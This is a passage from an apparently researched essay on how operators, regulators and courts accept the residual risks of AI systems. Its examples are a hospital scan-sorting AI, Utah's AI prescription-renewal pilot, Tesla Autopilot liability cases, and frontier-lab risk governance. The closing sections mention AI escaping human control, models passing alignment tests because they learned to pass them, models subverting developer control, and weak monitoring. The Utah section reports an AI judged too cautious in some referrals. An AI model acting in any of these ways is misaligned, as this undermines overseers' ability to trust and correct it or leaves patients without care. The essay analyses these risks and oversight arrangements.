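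The scans and the radiologists' readings do carry over to 4.3. The hospital can run it on all 26,000 scans, including the original 3,000, while 4.2 keeps sorting the live queue. A clean result would give 4.3 a limit of about 1 in 8,700 within days. This works only if the supplier never had those scans, since a version trained on them could rank them correctly and still fail on new ones. The hospital's records of how long patients waited under the old order are also still valid.

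The hospital must measure the new version's false alarms and its error rate for each group of patients, which it can do with the same archive. It must also check that 4.3 works with its scheduling software. It should measure the evening check again by planting urgent scans, because a radiologist who was good at spotting the faint clots that 4.2 missed may be worse at spotting different mistakes made by 4.3.

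The results should determine who has to approve the update:

- If 4.3 ranks every archived scan exactly as 4.2 did, perhaps because the supplier changed only the login screen, the head of radiology can install it and record the change.
- If some rankings differ but every group stays within its limit, the chief executive and the patient representative should sign again, with the differences in front of them.
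- If any group exceeds its limit, the hospital should keep 4.2.

The hospital can keep version 4.2 only if its contract allows it. Some suppliers run the software on their own servers and update every customer at once. An urgent security fix is a harder case, because the old version may be more dangerous than the new one. Accepting the new version for a fixed number of days would be reasonable in that case.

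Rerunning old cases works less well for AI agents because they may act differently on each run and their actions change what happens next. An operator that wants new models within 30 days of release, as the US military does, would have to repeat this work for almost every release.

### Changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In guidance for AI devices completed in December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The supplier can then release a planned change without a new application if the change passes its tests. If it fails, the supplier should record the failure and not release the change.

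A plan for the sorter might let the supplier retrain it for a new make of scanner if the retrained version missed no more than 1 in 100 urgent scans in a fresh test. The plan could not let the supplier turn the sorter into a tool that diagnoses cancer, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, systems that keep learning do not need a new assessment for changes that the supplier specified at the first one.

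Like Hegseth's general ranking of risks, such a plan means accepting software that nobody has built yet. The acceptance is much better informed, because the plan specifies the changes and the pass marks before anyone sees the results. The plan's main weakness for the hospital is that the supplier and the FDA agree on it without the hospital. Their test may include few post-surgical patients, so the hospital should still run each update on its own archive. It could also make its own plan with the patient representative, listing the updates that may go live once they pass.

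### New technology as a social experiment

These measures assume that the hospital knows roughly what could go wrong, which it may not with a newer technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have only limited experience of operating it. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too heavily to change it.

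Better prediction helps only up to a point, because some effects appear only in use. Van de Poel therefore proposes treating the introduction of such a technology as an experiment on society, and doing it gradually and deliberately. To find out when such an experiment is acceptable, he went through three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule) and adapted their requirements into sixteen conditions:

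| Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Exhaust other reasonable ways to learn about the risks; monitor risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Do good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for what |
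| Respect autonomy | Inform the people exposed; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people exposed influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be fair | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them more or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Van de Poel's list of conditions includes collective approval instead of individual consent. Hansson objects that individual consent gives everyone a veto, and van de Poel points out that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. He relies on the other conditions to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit.

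The sorter fails at least one condition, since patients cannot withdraw from the queue. Van de Poel would not necessarily forbid it, because he treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and explicitly not as a checklist. This approach is sensible for a queue, but it also lets an operator set aside any condition it finds inconvenient. The hospital should at least publish which conditions the sorter fails and why.

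The condition about lock-in matters because, after two years with the sorter, the hospital may have taken on more scans than the old queue could handle safely. The duty radiologist would still have the authority to stop the sorter, but might not dare to.

### The people who go first

Van Lier and colleagues build on this idea in their October 2026 paper, which concerns robots that keep learning after people start using them. Since nobody can align such a robot perfectly with human values, they ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and give three requirements:

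- **Limited.** There must be credible limits on the harm. Besides probability and severity, this depends on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up.
- **Justified.** Someone must be able to defend the risk publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress.
- **Modifiable.** People must be able to revise the judgment. The paper's example is playground equipment that was safe until hotter summers made it burn children.

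A robot would pass through four stages. Developers first make its abilities predictable and make its appearance match them, so it has eyes only if it can see. Experts then decide where it may work. Next it enters an organisation such as a museum, school or hospital, where staff gradually widen its tasks and rule out unwanted behaviour. People may use it at home only after that. At each stage, those in charge can stop or send the robot back.

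Staging reduces the number of people a fault can harm, but by itself it does little to protect the first people exposed. Suppose a hospital tests a supply robot on one ward of 30 beds, and the robot has an unknown fault that makes it block the path of emergency equipment. The fault endangers 30 patients instead of 900, but each of the 30 faces the same danger as they would without staging, while later patients get the repaired robot.

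The order of the stages makes this worse in one respect, because pupils and hospital patients are often less able to refuse a robot than an adult who buys one for her home. The paper starts with organisations because they have identifiable stakeholders and several layers of supervision, which is a real advantage. But van de Poel's condition on vulnerable people would still require that the patients on that ward get extra protection or a particular benefit. The hospital could start by using the robot in the laundry, or have staff approve each of its actions at first.

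Van Lier and colleagues leave open who should supervise the stages, and whether the framework suits systems based on language models.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying staged acceptance with such a system. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets AI legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The AI, supplied by the company Doctronic, may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Despite these limits, the permitted drugs include apixaban, a blood thinner, and several antidepressants.

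The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label. The AI checks for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. Doctors' checks then become lighter in three phases:

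1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient who it is, that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. She must consent to take part, and she can ask for a human doctor at any point. Doctronic does not have to tell her how often doctors disagree with the AI.

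Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when the pilot was still in phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who judged it too cautious in 31% of them.

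The 97% figure is generous because second doctors saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise the approval rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Even at 97%, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would lead to a renewal that neither doctor approved. In phase one a doctor can stop those renewals, but in phase two they would reach the pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them. Most might be harmless. In a status report after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements reported so far as "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower. It also noted that outside testers had found weaknesses a malicious user might exploit, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

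The first 250 patients are therefore well protected, perhaps better than in ordinary care, because both the AI and a doctor consider each renewal. The next 1,000 are the first patients whom the AI's mistakes can reach without a doctor checking the renewal first. Even if phase one produced no dangerous recommendations, by the rule of three there could still be up to 12 among those 1,000 patients. Pharmacists can still query a renewal, and Doctronic must label each one as coming from AI.

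The agreement also has gaps in how it stages acceptance. It lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass mark, so the pilot can move to the next phase based on the number of patients alone. News From The States reports that officials can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks, but without a pass mark they would have to decide afterwards what counts as a miss. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, far less than the agreement requires. The Office's director could make a change of that size by amending the safety protocol in writing, without a new agreement.

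The agreement's expiry date is unclear. It lasts twelve months from signing, with one possible extension of up to a year. The signatures date from October 2025, but the state's medical board dates the agreement 6 January 2026. Without an extension, the acceptance ended in October 2026 if the term runs from the signatures, or will end in January 2027 if it runs from the board's date.

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that an app from Nolla Health is allowed to issue first prescriptions for acne creams until 5 October 2027. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Even if the first 100 cases show no failures, the failure rate could still be up to 3%, which is easier to defend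 for acne cream than for a blood thinner. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three new pilots could eventually run without human review.

A state can waive only its own rules, so federal law is a separate matter. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the refill pilot. Patients therefore have no federal judgment that the system is safe.

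### Who can withdraw

Operators have the fullest power to withdraw. Doctronic and the state can each end their agreement at any time and for any reason, and the hospital can switch off its sorter.

A patient's ability to withdraw depends on the system. In Utah, she can ask for a doctor or renew her prescription in the usual way, if she has a doctor she can reach. The patient in the scan queue can't leave the queue without leaving the hospital.

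People outside an agreement can mostly only object to it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement after the state had made it. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), and the pilot continued because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The objection had some effect, since the state later set up a joint working group with the board. In May, *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) examined whether the AI should have access to patients' existing health records. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for stronger safeguards, although the board had no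 power to impose them on the pilot.

People who are neither patients nor clinicians have even less influence. The permitted drugs include cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant that can cause drowsiness. If a patient on a wrongly renewed prescription falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist, the cyclist will not have seen a disclosure or had a chance to ask for a doctor. The agreement preserves his right to sue Doctronic, but only after the crash can he use it. In the hospital, a patient may also be able to complain or, in some places, demand an explanation, but neither stops the sorter from operating.

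Operators could give outsiders a limited power to stop a system without giving each of them a veto. The hospital's patient representative, for example, could suspend the sorter for a week if one of the agreed triggers is met and the chief executive does not act. In Utah, the medical board could have a similar power to return the pilot to phase one, so that a doctor again reviews each renewal before the patient gets the drug.

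## What acceptance does to liability and compensation

If a wrongly renewed prescription in Utah leads to a patient or cyclist being injured, the compensation each can recover depends partly on what they accepted beforehand. A person who knowingly and voluntarily takes a risk may lose the right to sue over it, under a defence called assumption of risk. This defence cannot defeat the cyclist's claim because he accepted nothing, but the patient's claim is less secure.

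### Assumption of risk, consent and waivers

According to Amy Stein's law review article *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an American defendant who argues that an injured person assumed the risk must prove that she knew the facts that made the situation dangerous, knew that it was dangerous, appreciated the nature and extent of the danger, and exposed herself to it voluntarily. Some form of this defence survives in 48 of the 50 states.

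Courts can infer acceptance from conduct. A skier who breaks a leg on an ordinary slope usually has no claim, because falls are part of skiing and the resort owed her no protection from them. The law is less settled when someone knowingly faces a danger that another person's carelessness created. Most states now treat that as shared fault, which may reduce the injured person's compensation without ending the claim.

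Informed consent differs from assumption of risk in that it puts a duty on the doctor. A patient can sue over a risk nobody mentioned, even if the surgeon operated perfectly. By consenting, she accepts that surgery may go wrong despite proper care, but she doesn't accept a careless surgeon. Assumption of risk also depends on what the particular person knew, whereas the American tests for informed consent mostly use the standard of a reasonable patient or doctor.

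A waiver is a contract in which someone gives up claims in advance, often including claims for carelessness. In January 2022 at least 46 states allowed them, typically for activities such as skiing and bungee jumping. Courts often refuse to enforce waivers between employers and employees, and many waivers do not cover gross negligence. Medical care is another common exception. In *Tunkl v Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court invalidated a release that a Los Angeles hospital had made a patient sign before admitting him. British statutes go further by barring businesses from using a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. Under those statutes, a person's agreement to such a term does not by itself show that she accepted the risk.

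### Users who volunteer but know little

Stein noticed that AI companies can prove one half of the defence more easily than the other. Early users are often eager, so a company can easily show that they volunteered, but it is much harder to show that they understood the danger. If courts apply the defence broadly, most injured users could lose, but if they apply it narrowly, hardly any AI company could ever use it.

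Stein suggests borrowing from informed consent by looking at what the company disclosed and judging more objectively whether the user appreciated the risk. The emphasis on disclosure is attractive because it gives companies a reason to publish their error rates. The objective test is riskier for users, because most people skip the terms they agree to, and a court could treat them as knowing what a reasonable reader would have learned. Stein also separates knowing how a technology works from knowing its risks, which makes the problem look more manageable. A user can understand that a neural network misses 1 urgent scan in 100 without understanding how the network works.

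Recent lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, have raised the same issue through arguments about warnings and blame. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Tesla hit a fire engine with Autopilot on. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), the lawsuit alleged that he had believed the car would drive itself, and Tesla replied that he had ignored its warnings. The judge found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and allowed the case to go to trial, but Tesla settled in September 2026, so no jury decided whether he had understood the risk.

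### Benavides v. Tesla

The victims in another Autopilot case were bystanders. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, above the system's 45 mph limit for that road. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alert and did not use its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

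Tesla pointed out that McGee had to "acknowledge and indicate acceptance" of Autopilot's limits before first using its steering function. He testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely, but also that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In three months the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often parked briefly and switched Autopilot back on. Tesla had a record of this but did not significantly restrict his use.

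Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this argument in June 2025 because an injury can have more than one cause, and she let a jury hear claims about the car's design and warnings. She allowed the warnings claim partly because owners might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, as Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*.

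In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, including $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's third came to $19.5 million for her estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, Virginia Business reported. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

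Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least cap punitive damages at about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the verdict overturned, lists the appeal as pending.

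Tesla's best argument is that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Stempel, 2026). A manufacturer should not pay every time a driver reaches for a phone. But the plaintiffs complained about Tesla's own choices, such as letting drivers use Autopilot on a kind of road that its manual ruled out.

McGee's acceptance of Autopilot's limits could not bind Benavides Leon, who never saw the screen. His fault still reduced what her family could collect from Tesla, leaving them to seek the rest from him, and he had settled with the plaintiffs separately. His fault would have mattered far more if he had been the one killed. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, a driver with his 67% share of the fault would recover nothing in most states. In California, where Mendoza Martinez died, that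 driver could still recover a third of the damages.

### What contracts can move

Suppliers and operators can agree in advance which of them will pay for a claim. Suppose the contract for the hospital's scan sorter has three common terms. A disclaimer states that the supplier does not promise the sorter will flag every urgent scan. A cap limits what the supplier owes the hospital to a year's fees, say £150,000. An indemnity requires the hospital to repay the supplier anything that patients win from it.

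A patient then wins £2 million. If she sued the hospital, it can recover at most £150,000 from the supplier. If she sued the supplier, the hospital has to reimburse the supplier in full. The hospital bears nearly all the cost either way, although only the supplier can fix the software. The hospital should therefore refuse to indemnify the supplier for the supplier's own mistakes, and ask for a liability cap high enough to cover at least one serious injury.

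These terms cannot reduce the patient's claim, because she never agreed to them. They can still hurt her if they leave the cost with whichever party has less money or insurance. A promise from the supplier also does not release the hospital from its own duty to take care.

A regulator's approval can sometimes bar claims by people who had no part in it, which a private contract cannot do. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding route bars many state-law claims by patients against a device's manufacturer. Scan-sorting software normally reaches the American market by a less demanding route, so its supplier would usually lack this protection.

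### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

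Under the directive, other people's acceptance has little effect on an injured person's claim. Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, so a waiver would not protect the sorter's supplier from a claim under the directive. Article 13 allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party was also to blame. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed Angulo his full $70 million in compensation and could then have sought a contribution from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

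It also makes a case easier to prove. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, such as how the sorter ranked a patient's scan, in a form the patient can understand. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the supplier can rebut the presumption.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A patient could still lose a claim if the sorter wrongly downgrades no more scans than its stated limit, because the supplier will argue that nobody was entitled to expect better. Publishing the limit does not settle the question, since under the directive's recitals warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Publication does weaken the defence that science could not have discovered the defect at the time, because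 a supplier can hardly use that defence for a failure it had already measured.

These rules do not cover the hospital, which only uses the sorter. Recital 9 leaves claims based on contract or fault to national law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault claims involving AI easier to prove. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into their laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Patients in other countries generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company until their countries do the same.

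### Insurance and no-fault funds

Even a patient with a good case may be unable to prove that a delay harmed her. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months and cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Britain's highest court rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he probably would not have been cured even without the delay. Nozick thought compensation could make some risky acts permissible, but a right to sue does little to compensate people if their claims usually fail.

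Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that there is money to pay a claim. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate people the car injures, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A policy may exclude payment to an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical software update, but the insurer must still pay a cyclist hit by that owner's car.

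A no-fault fund compensates injured people whether or not anyone was to blame. New Zealand has run one for accidents since 1974, and since 2005 injured patients have not had to show that anyone made a mistake. They apply to a public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, which decides whether treatment caused the injury. "Treatment" includes diagnosis, failure to treat someone in time, faulty equipment, and the administrative systems that directly support care, so it would probably include a scan sorter. The scheme, funded by levies and taxes, pays for treatment and rehabilitation, 80% of lost earnings up to a maximum, and a lump sum for lasting impairment. If the patient dies, it supports their dependants.

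In return she gives up the right to sue for compensation, though she can still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct. The scheme excludes injuries caused mainly by the underlying illness or solely by a decision about how to allocate resources. A patient whose cancer spread because the sorter misranked her scan might therefore qualify, while a patient whose scan waited because the hospital had too few radiologists might not, even if the delay and harm were the same.

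New Zealand's scheme requires little proof, but the public pays most of the cost instead of the sorter's supplier. A fund for AI could charge suppliers, much as the American fund for vaccine injuries draws on a tax on each dose.

### When payment becomes a price

Charging for harm can make people feel entitled to cause it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report an experiment in which six of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently came to see staying late as a service they could buy. A hospital might similarly reason that paying injured patients £2 million a year is cheaper than spending £3 million on a better evening check.

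Withholding compensation would not solve this, because the hospital could then harm patients without paying. A better answer is to require payment and also keep the limits on risk. If no group of patients may face more danger than it did under the old queue, the hospital cannot pay to break that rule. Punitive damages similarly stop a company from treating ordinary compensation as a running cost. But they are unpredictable, and the three states supporting Tesla argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation.

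The objection is stronger against no-fault schemes, where the person who causes an injury may pay nothing extra. Studies of no-fault car insurance in the United States have had conflicting results on whether it leads to more deaths. An AI fund should therefore charge each supplier according to its own product's record.

### Which patients could sue the hospital

| What happened to the patient | Claim against the hospital | Claim against the supplier |
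|---|---|---|
| The sorter downgraded her urgent scan, and the hospital had skipped a test or rushed the evening check | Good, if an earlier reading would probably have prevented the harm | Possible, if the sorter was defective |
| The sorter downgraded her urgent scan, although everyone took reasonable care and it kept within its stated limit | Weak | Weak |
| Another patient's false alarm delayed her scan | Very weak, because she could rarely trace the harm to it | Very weak |
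| The sorter correctly ranked her scan as routine, and she waited longer | None | None |

A consent form would change little of this. Courts in California and Britain would not enforce a waiver of negligence claims. A form that only described the sorter's risks would help the hospital answer a complaint that nobody had told her about them. It might also support an argument that she assumed the risk, since the hospital could hardly argue that she did so knowingly if it had told her nothing. But she had no choice about her place in the queue, so the hospital would struggle to show that she took the risk voluntarily.

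A patient might also blame the radiologist who did the evening check. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten doctors, some of whom worried that they or their colleagues would defer to AI in a busy hospital. Fear of liability could increase this deference, because a doctor who expects blame for overriding the software may stop using her own judgement. The hospital could reduce that fear by writing down what a proper check involves and supporting anyone who carries it out.

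The patients in the table's second row are in the most troubling position. Their injuries are the residual risk that the chief executive accepted, and they may get nothing because everyone did what they had promised. The hospital could compensate them without requiring proof of fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrong downgrades cause two deaths and 20 serious injuries a year, and that the hospital pays £500,000 for each death and £50,000 for each injury. The total is £2 million a year, or £10 for each of its 200,000 scans. If £10 a scan would make the sorter too expensive, the hospital could afford it only because injured patients were bearing part of the cost.

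## Catastrophic AI risks that fall on everyone

No court or fund could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed everyone. Some AI researchers and developers think advanced AI could cause one, for instance by escaping human control or by helping someone build a weapon. Nobody knows how likely this is. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a tournament in which the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among generalists with strong forecasting records.

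Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected toll is about eight million deaths, although in 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody would die. Each person's risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times what HSE ordinarily allows the public to bear in a year. Nobody can avoid it by moving house, changing hospitals or never using a computer. A developer also can't show by trial that the risk is that low, because the rule of three would require testing the model in 3,000 worlds without a catastrophe in any of them.

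### Who signs at the companies

As of December 2026, the companies that build the most capable models decide for themselves whether such risks are low enough.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy has given the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects most of the board, so it could eventually replace directors who tolerated too much risk. The main evidence is a periodic risk report.

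OpenAI's rules are the most explicit about accepting risk. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a staff group reviews tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk, and a board committee can overrule it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

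Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company can release it only after internal governance bodies find its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

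Employees and directors can object under these arrangements, but nobody represents the people outside the companies who would die in a catastrophe. The companies have also reserved the right to relax their rules if competitors don't adopt similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause training if its safeguards fell short, arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. That argument may hold for any one company, but if five companies each reason that the others would run the risk anyway, all five will run it, and nobody will have accepted the combined risk.

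### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, a company defines measurable tiers of capability, explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and allows a safety margin. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. One company could therefore withhold a model that helps a novice make a known poison, while another could release that model and withhold only those that help an expert invent a new poison.

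The Code requires each company to commit to its criteria in writing and send them to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, impose fines and, in serious cases, order a model off the European market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. This means an official can object on Europeans' behalf, although mostly after the company has made its own judgment. People in Nigeria or Brazil would share the harm from any catastrophe, but they have no official with comparable powers to object for them.

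### What outside reviewers made of "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively raised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings after finding an eleven-month gap in a safeguard, during which it had accepted more risk than it knew about.

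METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

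If the low rating depends on the model being unable to do much damage, it becomes harder to justify with each more capable successor, even if the company's safeguards stay just as good. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication, though it asked only for minor changes.

METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence before. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a small staff survey that counted a missing answer as a "no". METR changed its mind partly because of evidence that whoever approved the model's release could not have had, since it emerged afterwards. This included the lack of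 any public report that the model had automated a key field.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. That reason is legitimate, but the public can see METR's conclusion and little of the evidence behind it.

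Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make risk claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A model may score well on an alignment test because it learned in training to pass such tests. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedure, but the procedure may measure the wrong thing.

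### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
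- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks judging OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is useful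 because readers can at least learn where evidence is missing.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees can point assessors to problems they would not have thought to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already chosen the areas it wanted outsiders to examine and had asked for time to fix problems before publication.

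In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team whose reports it cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions.

Embedded assessors are closer to NASA's technical authority than a yearly review is, because they can inspect the raw evidence while there is still time to act on it. But when the technical authority disagrees with a decision, that decision goes to a higher level. Embedded assessors can mainly report what they found, and the companies still decide whether to proceed.

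### If nobody can consent

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has accused AI companies of playing "Russian roulette" with everyone on Earth without permission. He wants governments to make developers prove that the risk is below a set limit, as they do with nuclear power stations. Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), goes further and argues that nobody could give informed consent to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because nobody can explain or predict what it would do.

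Yampolskiy's premise is too strong, since it would also rule out consent to a new drug with unknown side effects. But a drug trial exposes a few volunteers who can leave, and other people survive to learn from it. With superintelligence, the greater obstacle to consent is that developers would have to ask eight billion people and let each of them opt out.

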